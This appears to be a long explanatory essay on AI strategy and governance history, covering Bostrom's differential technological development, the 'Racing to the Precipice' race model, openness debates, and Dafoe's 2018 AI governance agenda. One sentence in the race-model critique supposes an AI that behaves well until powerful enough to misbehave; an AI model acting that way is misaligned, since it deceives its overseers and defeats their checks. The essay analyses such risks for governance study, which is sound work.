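Bostrom did not think bans on dangerous inventions could solve these problems. In the 2002 paper, he argued that people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least while many independent states existed and surveillance was limited. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal with a self-copying machine that destroys the natural environment.

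Bostrom thought people had more influence over when technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive at all. He therefore proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, this means developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before anyone develops new biological weapons. In *Superintelligence* he restated the principle with more emphasis on existential risk.

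In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg uses vaccines to show why the order in which technologies arrive matters. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. He also reviewed past attempts to control technology. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they had strong incentives to have it, or when many parties were involved. The most advanced AI of 2026 depends on enormous data centres, which makes it easier to control than most software, but many companies and governments want it, and no single authority can decide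 for all of them.

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that bear on the best order in which to develop technologies. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or nuclear war, comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and depends mainly on how well people handle it. Delay increases exposure to state risks but may reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

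Suppose building a superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and waiting 50 years would reduce this to 10 per cent. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it goes ahead now, so waiting is better. If the other dangers carry a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance falls to about 70 per cent, and waiting is worse.

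In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. But he judged the risks of staying in the present state to be low compared with the step risk of the transition to AI, so he generally did not favour hurrying. Kenzi Amodei questioned this in *Superintelligence 27*, pointing to the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that seems to have stopped life elsewhere from spreading visibly through space. If civilisations usually destroy themselves before they can spread, the present state may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. A hostile superintelligence would explain the empty sky less well, because it would probably spread through space itself.

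### AI first or another technology first

The order of two dangerous technologies matters most when one of them can make the other safe. Suppose technology A carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, AI carries a 20 per cent risk, and a safe superintelligence would remove all the danger from A.

- If AI comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. Humanity either fails at AI or succeeds and no longer has to worry about A.
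- If A comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent.
- If A comes first and the delay gives people enough time to halve the risk from AI, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent.

The more dangerous technology should therefore come first unless waiting makes it much safer. In this example, facing A first is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the risk from AI to about 11 per cent. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2002 to argue for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology.

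The case for building AI before other dangerous technologies also depends partly on politics after people build a safe AI. If several rival powers have such systems and cannot agree on how to control A, the danger from A may remain. If it does, the total risk is 28 per cent in either order. Bostrom acknowledged in 2017 that whether superintelligence removes other risks may depend partly on whether the world is unipolar or multipolar.

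Changing the order in which technologies arrive is also harder than choosing it, because developing one technology sometimes tends to bring about another. Bostrom calls this "technology coupling". Someone might want to accelerate whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain into a computer, because an emulated person would start with human motives. But the research might first teach engineers enough about the brain to build a new kind of AI that borrows a few of its mechanisms and has no human motives. In that case, speeding up the safer technology would have brought the dangerous one closer. Brundage notes that Bostrom considered brain emulation at some length but did not reach a strong conclusion.

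Making people more intelligent presents a similar difficulty. In Betz's reconstruction of the book's arguments, there is a reason to slow cognitive enhancement, because it is a possible route to superintelligence, and a reason to speed it up, because it could help people solve the control problem. Enhancement would help on balance if safety depends more on insight than AI development does. If both benefit equally, researchers might reach the same danger sooner.

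People who agree on all these facts might still want different things. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence were delayed by ten years, nearly a tenth of the people now alive could die before they benefit from its cures for disease and ageing. Someone who gives priority to present people therefore has a strong reason to want speed, while someone who counts future generations equally would accept a long delay for a small reduction in existential risk.

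### A model in which safety slows a team down

A project that wants to delay may be unable to because of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem, which Bostrom drew on in *Superintelligence* (2014).

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

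A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. It gains by overtaking the leader only if

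*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety level as high as *d*/*e*, or to 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader goes above *d*/*e*, it may lose the race.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the teams' knowledge of AI safety stays the same. If the enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and there is no disaster.

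Every team in the model could build a completely safe AI by choosing a safety level of 1, so the 80 per cent risk comes entirely from competition. MIRI worried most about the opposite situation, in which a careful project has no rivals but does not know how to make its AI safe.

One can also use the same model to defend technical research. Armstrong and colleagues assume that complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit. If researchers halved this loss, the second team would gain only half as much speed from each precaution it gave up, which has the same effect as doubling the leader's lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. Halving the loss of capability therefore reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity.

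### Why more information can increase the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. These teams all choose the same safety level and have an equal chance of winning. A small cut in safety makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

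In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. A team that finds it is weak has a reason to take risks, while a very capable team has less need to. The table gives the chance of disaster for examples calculated from the paper's formulas. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking in the race.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
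|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their chances. In the first example, two such teams both take full precautions, because skimping could ruin a success they might have had anyway. When they can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that the race is close and that a small cut in safety would decide it.

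Teams sometimes take less risk when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. In the third row, skill matters little and enmity is moderate, so a team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes more risk than it would if it could see how far ahead it was.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the first example, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent, even if the teams know nothing about each other. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

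Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies, merging teams and favouring kinds of AI research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They are more cautious about secrecy, which could keep teams from learning that a race is close but would also make it harder for them to trust each other or check whether a rival was keeping an agreement.

### What the race model leaves out

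The percentages depend on a scale on which complete safety means giving up exactly one unit of capability. Nobody knows the real amount, so the percentages are not forecasts. The results about whether a factor raises or lowers the danger are more reliable, such as the claim that less enmity reduces it.

The teams in the model also choose their safety levels only once and agree on what each level means. Real developers learn as they go, negotiate, and disagree about the danger. A team that wrongly believes its AI is safe may take an enormous risk without being hostile to its rivals. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of mistake, in which researchers wrongly think their machine is friendly, and better relations between teams would not remove that danger.

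Readers who discussed the paper in *AI arms race* pointed out other omissions. One suggested that teams would have to make their systems at least partly safe for them to work in the real world. If so, precautions would sometimes help a team win. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

Another reader asked about adding a government regulator. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, if a regulator could stop any team from going below a safety level of just over 0.8, the second team could not cut its safety enough to overtake the leader. The leader could therefore take every precaution and still win. The rule would reduce the risk from 80 per cent to zero without requiring complete safety. But the regulator would need a reliable way to measure safety and the power to enforce the rule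 on every team, including those in other countries.

### Openness and the option to pause

Bostrom applied this reasoning to real companies in his 2017 paper on openness. AI researchers regularly published their methods and much of their code, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Bostrom thought more openness would probably be good in the short and medium term because it would spread useful technology, but he had doubts about openness in the final stages before superintelligence.

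If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are likely to be close to the lead. Bostrom considers a case in which the safety work for a finished AI takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead may have to choose between skipping it and letting a less careful rival win. The same problem arises if the safety methods reduce performance, for example by making the AI run a hundred times slower.

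Developers might agree to wait, but the more of them there are, the harder it is to reach an agreement and the more likely that at least one will refuse. Openness could also speed up AI in general. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness would help it less than other AI research and leave it further behind.

The main argument for openness is that it prevents a small group from controlling advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of such a concentration of power, and that people working on AI safety disagreed about how open research should be.

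Bostrom accepted that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he was unsure whom it would favour. If computing power is the scarce resource, shared algorithms would favour the governments and large companies that can afford the most computers. If everyone already has enough computing power and only one insight is missing, openness could let a small group supply it and take the lead.

Openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals still seemed beneficial to him, whether one prioritised present or future people. He also favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and oversee its plans. Such openness could help others judge or improve a project without giving them the means to overtake it.

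Nine years later, the AI company Anthropic revised its safety policy in a way that closely matches Bostrom's example. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the February revision dropped this promise, and the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

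Bostrom's argument helps explain the change. If a careful developer pauses during a close race, it may mainly let a less careful one take the lead. But in the race model, the leader takes the most risk when its lead is small, so the new policy removes the promise in the situation where it would matter most. If every leading developer adopted the same policy and none had a significant lead, none would pause, even if they all thought a pause was necessary. To pause, they would need an agreement with each other or a rule that applied to all of them.

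The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes a June 2026 statement by Anthropic that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. This is consistent with the February revision, since a company may be unwilling to stop alone but willing to stop if others do. The institute, however, sees such announcements as a way for technology companies to manufacture public trust. A company gives up little by making such a statement, so its willingness to accept binding limits would be better evidence of what it wants.

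### How talk of a race can make one more likely

Developers respond to what they believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of a real race from those of describing AI development as a race. Either can encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask what AI researchers could do about these dangers, and look for ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation.

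In the race model, talk of a race can do harm by increasing enmity. It may also persuade a developer with a comfortable lead that its rivals are close behind. The developer might then take fewer precautions, and its rivals might notice and do the same, which would start an actual race.

Political leaders had given Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh good reason to worry. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that belief in a race would make everyone rush to use unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. A later article, *Against the new space race*, objected that comparing AI with the space race makes technology look like a contest with one winner and pressures governments to regulate less.

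Changing the language would not remove the competition, however. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that talk of a race partly reflects real changes, including competition between companies for a small number of skilled researchers. In *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperation, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) lists separate contests for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. He also notes that competition can drive innovation. A race to sell better translation software differs from a race for a decisive strategic advantage, and a government that confuses the two could see an ordinary commercial rival as a threat to its survival.

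### The common good principle and Brundage's criticism

Bostrom's answer to racing was collaboration, which would give projects less reason to rush, allow them to share ideas about safety and make them more likely to share the benefits. He also proposed the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. If developers sincerely accepted it, they would have less to fear from a rival's success, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model.

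But a developer can announce the principle without changing its behaviour, and rivals may not believe the announcement. Even sincere people may disagree about which ideals are widely shared, or whether to trust a particular company or government to serve them. The principle therefore needs institutions that can check what developers do and settle such disagreements.

Brundage thought Superintelligence had least to offer on strategy. He admired its analysis of how to make AI safe, but found the chapters on society fairly abstract. He wrote that the principle of differential technological development was hard to disagree with, but that Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. He also thought Bostrom recommended collaboration without explaining how to get competing companies to invest in each other, or how to make scientists and engineers more concerned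 about safety.

Brundage pointed to responsible innovation, an established field that studies how society can guide research and bring public values into the design and governance of technology. Its researchers had already found that intervening in ongoing innovation is complicated. They had also long argued for something like the common good principle, so he was unsure how much Bostrom's version added.

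This criticism is fair as far as practical advice goes, but Bostrom had a reason to stay general, since nobody in 2014 knew who would build advanced AI or how. Brundage's approach has the advantage of applying even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. He argued that AI already affected billions of people, so designing and governing it more democratically could be important regardless.

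## AI governance as a field: the 2018 research agenda

Brundage had found Bostrom's chapters on strategy too abstract to act on. Making Bostrom's ideas concrete required experts in arms control, trade, public opinion and constitutions, and very few such experts were studying advanced AI. Dafoe wrote his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), to draw them in. It is more than fifty pages long and consists mostly of questions. The first draft dates from July 2017 and version 1.0 from 27 August 2018.

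The agenda takes the strategic view without opposing technical research. Dafoe devotes a chapter to AI safety and thanks Soares and Yudkowsky, as well as Bostrom, Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, for comments, conversations or related work.

### The governance problem and the scenario behind it

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions that will best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. This covers much more than law. It would include a habit among engineers of reporting accidents, a company's voting rules or a treaty between governments. He also describes the aim as giving the people who build and use advanced AI suitable goals and incentives, enough time, training and support, and an organisation that lets them act for everyone's benefit.

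Dafoe uses "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they have general intelligence. He concentrates on transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Other writers had used "transformative" for anything from the reorganisation of one industry to a change as large as the industrial revolution. Dafoe chose a definition between these, partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Under his definition, a reliable lie detector used by a police state might count as transformative.

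He describes a hypothetical case to show why the work is urgent. A year from now, a leading laboratory realises that with a big push it could probably develop new superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in persuasion, cyber-operations, military strategy or AI research. The laboratory and its government have to decide what to do, though nobody knows which ability will come first, how several modest ones might combine, or how difficult it will be to make the system safe.

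The scenario does not depend on an intelligence explosion, but it leaves so little time that everyone involved would have to rely largely on plans and institutions already in place. Negotiating a treaty can easily take longer than 24 months. Dafoe thought the scenario likely enough to prepare for. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable, since the respondents were experts in building AI rather than in predicting its progress.

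Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk, beginning with robust totalitarianism. Cheap sensors, lie detection and automated persuasion could help a ruler find and disrupt opponents early. Autonomous weapons could also remove an old check on dictators, who have so far needed soldiers willing to carry out their orders.

Another source of risk is war between great powers. A country might attack because AI gave an overwhelming advantage to whoever struck first, or because it expected a rival's AI to shift the balance of power. AI could also speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it, and start a war that neither side wanted.

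The list also includes misaligned AI, MIRI's main concern. Dafoe thinks this risk is probably much greater if laboratories or countries are racing, because safety work is likely to take time and resources. The remaining danger is that competition slowly erodes what people value, as in Bostrom's example of the group that falls behind because it spends money on art. At each step, people must choose between pursuing their values and adapting to the competition to keep their wealth and power.

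Dafoe describes all these risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible. A company that skips safety work may get most of the profit from finishing early, but it bears only a tiny share of the harm from a global disaster. He concludes that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. The claim that they are sufficient is harder to accept, because if nobody can work out how to align a superintelligence, institutions can remove that risk only by preventing anyone from building one.

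### Building a city

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters of research, which he compares to the work of planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning about the building materials, such as the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like learning what developers, residents and businesses want, and how these groups might harm one another. Work on AI ideal governance is like drawing up a plan for a good city that the groups could agree to build.

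The technical landscape covers what AI systems might be able to do, when, and at what cost. Dafoe first asks whether progress could be both rapid and broad. If most transformative abilities arrive at almost the same time, there is little point in studying their order.

Rapid progress could come from an overhang, a stock of some resource that developers cannot yet use. Dafoe illustrates this with the formula

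progress = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*),

in which the scarcest input sets the level of progress. Let *X* be the quality of algorithms, *Y* computing power and *Z* data. If *Y* and *Z* have both reached 1 but *X* is still 0, progress is 0. One discovery that raises *X* to 1 also raises progress to 1, because the computers and data are already waiting. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris another reason to expect a jump. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. If it takes ten million times as much, the developer can run ten million copies on the same computers as soon as training ends.

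The same cluster includes forecasting. Dafoe describes a useful warning sign as a milestone that AI developers will almost certainly have reached if some important event is near, and almost certainly will not have reached otherwise. He also wants milestones with a reasonable chance of occurring soon, ideally close to 50 per cent, because forecasters who consider only events with a chance below 1 per cent learn very little when none of them happens.

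AI politics is about what companies, governments and the public will do. Dafoe asks, for example, what might suddenly make the public care about AI, as Sputnik made Americans care about space in 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade people that the satellite was not very important. Within months, the United States had still reorganised its technology policy and created the research agency now known as DARPA. A similar shock over AI could lead to a government programme that neither officials nor AI researchers had wanted.

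Dafoe's other political questions include whether AI companies would move abroad if a country taxed them to support people who have lost their jobs, and if so, whether governments could agree on a global tax to stop them. He also asks when a state might take control of AI research or close it to outsiders. He thinks those in the lead should arguably keep their abilities from spreading if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, but he asks whether this premise is reliable, citing an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

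In his work on ideal governance, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate. His questions include which values different groups share, how to protect a powerful institution from both a dictator and an oppressive majority, and which arrangement could stop a dangerous project with the least intrusion. At a conference in Boston in 2017, he said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were asking which voting rule should control a superintelligence. He had no complete proposal of his own, but thought any institution developing a superintelligence should have a constitution, enough openness for outsiders to check that it was following the constitution, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

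Dafoe argues that an ideal plan could help even competing groups cooperate, by assuring the powerful ones that the outcome will be acceptable to them. He also thinks some agreements, such as commitments to share future wealth, are easier to reach early, while nobody knows who will have it.

Suppose two companies have an equal chance of winning 100 units of wealth, and the loser will get nothing. If each company values wealth at the square root of the amount, its chance of winning is worth (√100 + √0) ÷ 2 = 5. An agreement that the winner will give the loser 20 units raises this to (√80 + √20) ÷ 2, or about 6.7, so both should sign it. Once one company has won, keeping everything is worth 10 to it and sharing is worth only about 8.9, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree and would need to be bound by its earlier promise. Much of the problem is therefore finding an institution that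 could enforce such a promise against the richest company in the world.

### The policy desiderata

For the goals of ideal governance, Dafoe drew on a paper he had written with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, a colleague at FHI. They identified what would be unusual about making policy in a world with superintelligence, and worked out which considerations should therefore count for more than in ordinary policy. Dafoe's group, GovAI, summarised the paper in its annual report for 2018.

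They called this a vector field approach. A vector field assigns a direction to every point in a space, like arrows on a wind map. Similarly, the three hoped to show people with different political views which way to move from where they started, without asking them all to accept one ideal society. A socialist and a libertarian might disagree about how high taxes should be today and still both have reason to support sharing wealth more widely if AI made the world a thousand times richer.

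Dafoe's agenda lists eleven of these desiderata, including rapid progress, AI safety, universal benefit, avoiding turbulence, wisdom, and the ability to act quickly and decisively. Another is conditional stabilisation, the world's ability to stabilise itself against dangerous developments if necessary. He sees a conflict between two broader principles behind the list, security and autonomy. Preventing every dangerous project might require central control of AI development or extensive surveillance, but people and countries also want to remain free.

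The list makes Bostrom's common good principle more specific by addressing questions that "for the benefit of all humanity" leaves out, such as how fast to develop AI and how much disruption to accept. But it does not specify how much of one good to give up for another. Two governments could endorse all eleven desiderata and still disagree about whether inspectors should be able to enter a private laboratory.

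### How hard safety is, and how much governance it requires

Governance researchers need to know how difficult alignment is even if they do not work on it themselves. In particular, they need to understand what Dafoe calls the safety production function. In economics, a production function shows how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Here the output is safety, and the inputs might include money, computing power, talent, time for testing, limits on what the finished system can do, and a culture in which people report risks.

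He sorts opinions about the difficulty of AI safety by how much more it takes to develop AI safely, whether in money, time or whatever else matters most.

If the problem is easy, developers can reliably prevent a catastrophe for about 1 to 10 per cent of what the system costs to develop. If it is of medium difficulty, safety costs perhaps 10 to 100 per cent. If it is hard or nearly impossible, safety costs more than the system itself, possibly much more. Dafoe compares this last case to landing on the moon on the first attempt in an untested rocket. His possible answers also include that nobody knows how hard the problem is.

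People who think the difficulty is medium can still disagree about the danger. Some believe that companies already have enough reason to pay for safety, just as bridge builders have reason to prevent collapses. Others expect a few accidents to correct the incentives by bringing lawsuits, regulation and pressure from customers. This works only if people can recover from the early accidents. A third group thinks incentives will never be quite right but people will manage anyway, as they have with nuclear weapons. The most pessimistic expect ambition, overconfidence and misunderstanding to keep developers from taking enough care.

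The time that safety work takes affects the need for governance. In an invented example, a laboratory needs 24 months to build a powerful system and is six months ahead of a rival that will take no precautions. The laboratory cannot begin its safety work until the system exists.

| Safety cost as a share of development time | Extra time for safety | Time still needed when the rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
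| 5% | 1.2 months | none |
| 25% | 6 months | none |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 18 months |
| 200% | 48 months | 42 months |

If safety work adds 25 per cent to the leader's development time, the leader can do all of it without help and finish at the same time as its rival, provided its estimate of the lead is right. If it adds 100 per cent, the rival has an unsafe system 18 months before the leader has a safe one. To prevent this, somebody would have to delay the rival, persuade it to do the same safety work or merge the two projects. At 200 per cent, an agreement would have to hold for years while each side wondered whether the other was cheating.

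The table also shows the value of technical research to someone who cares mostly about governance. Halving the extra development time needed for safety, from 100 to 50 per cent, cuts the missing time by two-thirds, from 18 months to six. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine learning researchers, Dafoe also asks whether they can do safety work in parallel with the rest of development. If the leader could do half of its 24 months of safety work while building the system, the missing time would again be six months. Dafoe also asks whether developers could demonstrate that a system is safe and whether everyone would agree on what "safe" means. A precaution that adds little development time may still need a lot of governance if rivals cannot tell whether anyone has taken it.

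Safety precautions may also make the finished system less capable. Dafoe expects this problem to be manageable if the loss is small and small differences in performance bring little extra profit or power. Customers might hardly notice if a safe translation program were 5 per cent slower, but the same difference in speed might decide who wins in an automated cyberattack. So the same safety method might be easy to introduce in one use of AI and very hard in another.

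### From a standards agency to a monopoly

If a race leaves too little time for safety, countries might use an international body to slow it down. Dafoe describes four models, each giving the body more power than the one before.

1. A safety agency sets and administers standards, so that everyone knows what complying means.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency also checks whether countries comply. If one does not, the body can authorise others to impose sanctions.
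3. A stronger institution has enough power to enforce the rules itself.
4. An international authority controls the dangerous technology and has a monopoly on developing it.

Dafoe thinks the first model is feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. In the example above, a safety agency would help if the two laboratories were willing to take precautions but could not agree on which ones. It would do little about a rival determined to win. An authority with a monopoly would end the race, but whoever controlled it might also control the world. Dafoe therefore says the stronger models must be designed very carefully, and asks whether the great powers would accept them.

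Dafoe takes the last model from American proposals of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, first in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and then in the Baruch Plan. He told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the proposals' failure, and he did not think the episode was a clean test of whether international control could work. But he also explained why international control of AI might be harder. The 1946 report identified stages in the production of nuclear material that a country would hardly need unless it wanted a bomb, so inspectors would know where to look. With AI, the same system can often do both harmless and dangerous work, and the economic rewards for developing it are much greater.

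In his agenda, Dafoe suggests that countries are more likely to cooperate when they all see large gains from it, trust one another, agree on what compliance means and can check for it quickly. It also helps if they have little to gain by cheating and would have time to respond if another country cheated. He thought AI compared badly with other technologies on most of these points. But he hoped that countries would come to see the danger of an unrestricted race and that new technical methods would make checking easier. He also thought relations between China and the West in 2018 were fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

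### From "AI strategy" to "AI governance"

In his 2017 Boston talk, Dafoe called the subject "AI strategy" and presented it and AI safety as the two ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Governance was only the last of four topics, after races, military uses and economics.

He began that talk with a graph of deaths in war. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most battle deaths. If the pattern extends to wars larger than any that has happened, most of the expected harm comes from those that would kill a billion people or more. He concluded that researchers should study such wars even though they are very unlikely. There are no data on wars of that size, however, so the result depends on how one extends the graph. The agenda's focus on extreme risks rests on the same reasoning and has the same weakness.

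The talk also included a conjecture that alignment might not be very hard if developers had long enough to test a finished system, and almost impossible if they did not. Someone in the audience thought this too optimistic, because people have argued for thousands of years about what is good. Dafoe replied that the conjecture was only about whether a person who already knew what they wanted could build a machine to pursue it. He said that how to combine different people's wishes and what people ought to want were separate questions, which later became the cluster on ideal governance.

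His slides on *Governing the AI Revolution* used a simpler scale of difficulty than the agenda, in which safety added 10, 100 or 1,000 per cent to development costs. The agenda lowered the top of the scale to anything above 100 per cent and added the competing views about incentives. This improved the scale because a 50 per cent cost is a very different problem depending on whether a company wants to pay it.

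The name "AI governance" also took on a wider meaning. In January 2018, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk Dafoe gave at Stanford, still used it for one cluster of research within the larger problem. By August it was the name of the whole field, and Dafoe had renamed the cluster "AI ideal governance". The change helped him recruit from political science, where governance is an ordinary subject, but the word now had two meanings. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) separated them. In the descriptive sense, governance is the processes, good or bad, that people use to make and carry out decisions. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptable ones.

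### Earlier maps of the same ground

Others had written down research questions about AI and society before Dafoe. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a set of research priorities through the Future of Life Institute. The institute also produced a longer list for people seeking grants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It includes several questions that Dafoe later asked, such as when governments might ban or nationalise AI projects, what makes international collaboration possible, and whether a world with several advanced AI projects would be safer than a world with one. It also suggests criteria for judging a policy, such as whether anyone can enforce it and verify compliance.

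The difference is mainly in emphasis. Only the last of the survey's 27 pages before the references is specifically about policy and collaboration. The survey puts its questions about how governments will respond under forecasting AI progress, as if politics were another trend to predict. Dafoe made politics a subject in its own right and asked how people might change the outcome.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published a roadmap for AI policy in 2017. He organised it around justice, the use of force, safety certification, privacy and power, and the effects of automation on work and taxation. He thought too much attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms. Many lawyers and officials who had never heard of superintelligence would have recognised Calo's list as AI policy, so Dafoe cannot have defined the field for them.

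*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., February 2018) was narrower. It surveyed how people might use AI to do harm and how others might predict, prevent or limit that harm. GovAI, which largely prepared the report, says more than 50 news outlets covered it. The subject was also easier to explain to governments, since every state already has people whose job is to stop attacks.

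Dafoe added a map of the field for researchers worried about extreme risks. It connected AI safety to international relations, economics and constitutional design, and named the combination "AI governance". GovAI called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce the field's important problems. The group was judging its own director's work, but none of the four earlier documents covered as much of the ground between alignment and world politics.

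### What readers did with the agenda

By the end of 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and more than ten research outputs for the year. It had received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, as well as support from Open Philanthropy and others. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy and a paper by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe on attack and defence dealt with questions in the agenda, but they are weak evidence of the agenda's influence because the group had started much of this work before version 1.0 came out.

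Dafoe also presented the agenda to other academics, including at Oxford's international relations colloquium in October 2018 (University of Oxford, *AI Governance*, 2018). He had found political scientists interested but unsure how to do the work. When he spoke at Yale, someone asked how he would study the future empirically. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers should let the question determine the method, even if that meant giving up the experiments and statistics that some of their colleagues preferred. Good historical comparisons can help, but a young academic who needs to publish may still choose a question with better data.

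The agenda succeeded more clearly as teaching material. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers, used Dafoe's sections on international security and ideal governance as a week's reading. In his 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe revised his account of the field. He treated superintelligence as one of three perspectives, alongside a world of many interacting AI systems and AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. He also argued that researchers might help most by building expertise and relationships that would improve important decisions later. In 2021, his group left Oxford.

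In the preface, Dafoe calls the agenda long, dense, not comprehensive, and not authoritative on the many subjects outside his expertise. He says that focusing on extreme risks does not mean they are likely or matter most. Ideal governance was the least developed part, both in the document and among the people working on the subject. Some other questions mattered only under certain assumptions. Changes in domestic politics, for instance, would be less relevant if general AI arrived within ten years.

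Dafoe declined to say which questions researchers should answer first. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen six topics for MIRI and explained their criteria. Dafoe also gave criteria, such as importance and neglect, but advised people to choose according to their own skills and interests. His approach was reasonable when nobody knew which question would prove decisive, but it made progress hard to judge because almost any competent study of AI and politics could count as a contribution.

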